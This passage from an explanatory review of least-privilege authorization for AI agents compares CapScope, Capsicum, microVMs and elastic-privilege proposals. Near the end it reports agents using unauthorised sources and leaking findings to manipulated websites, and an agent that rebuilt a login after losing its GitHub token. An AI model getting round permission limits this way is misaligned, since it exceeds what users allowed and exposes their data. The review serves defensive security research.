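The model names a file in text, and CapScope looks up whether the agent may use it. CapScope calls its permissions "capabilities", but they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense because the agent never holds an unforgeable reference to the file.

Capsicum is closer to Hardy's idea. Robert Watson and colleagues presented it in 2010 for FreeBSD, an operating system descended from Unix. It builds on file descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs use to refer to files and connections they have opened. A program opens what it needs and then enters "capability mode", after which it can't open anything else just by naming it. The programmer can also limit each descriptor, for instance to reading only.

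The kernel enforces these limits, so they apply to everything the program does. CapScope checks only tool calls, so it can't limit what the project's test code does once an agent has started it. Its rules for reading files don't fully cover search commands either. *Authority Is Not a String* therefore says that CapScope still needs a sandbox around the process. A sandbox that keeps credentials outside would complement CapScope's limits on what each agent may do by restricting what the test code can find.

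### Software that expects ambient authority

The usual objection to all these designs is that ordinary software relies on ambient authority and breaks without it. Programs read settings from the home folder, keep temporary files in shared places and open network connections as needed. Goel makes the same point about agents, writing that their excess authority is "difficult to constrain without breaking functionality".

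Capsicum's developers needed very little code to put tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, into capability mode. But tcpdump could then no longer look up domain names, because the standard lookup code opens files and connections itself, so the developers had to change how the program did its lookups. Such changes are practical for a few important programs, but not for every compiler, test runner and package manager that a coding agent might use.

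Much of the breakage caused by limiting an agent's authority is arguably avoidable. In *AuthorityLens*, the usual ways of installing a local JavaScript package, creating a Python environment and encrypting a configuration file all needed a reviewer's approval, because they touched cache or temporary files outside the allowed folders. The researchers found other ways to get the same results without that access. Other tasks, such as installing a program at a fixed location outside the project, did need the extra authority.

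A more general approach is to leave the software alone and change its environment. A program in a microVM can still open any file it finds and use a Docker service, but the microVM contains only the files and the private Docker service that somebody put there. The program keeps the ambient authority it relies on, but only over things that are safe for it to control. This approach seems better for shell commands. Checks such as CapScope's suit the agent's own tool calls, because the software that makes those calls is new and developers can still change it.

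Neither reply handles tasks that change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that summarises a code repository's open issues. A token that could only read that repository would have prevented an attack on it. But the user might next ask the agent to fix the code, which requires write access, and then make a request involving a different repository. The paper proposes letting the agent ask for more access, while making broader access progressively harder to get.

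Narrow permissions can also lead an agent to seek information or access elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) studied web agents that lacked some of the information their task required. Across six models, this gap was the main reason agents turned to sources the user hadn't authorised and then revealed what they found to manipulated websites. Instructing the agents to follow least privilege only partly reduced the leaks, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Microsoft's agent did something similar when it lost its GitHub token and rebuilt the login. Anyone who narrows an agent's permissions should therefore enforce the limit in software and give the agent a legitimate way to ask for what it lacks.

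Scientists, AI developers and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced ten principles for managing agents, the first of which is least privilege. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a system achieves least privilege. It argues that they should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. AIRGuard's results on DTAP-150 look excellent if only blocked attacks are counted, but anyone deciding whether to install it would also want to know about the harmless tasks it prevented.
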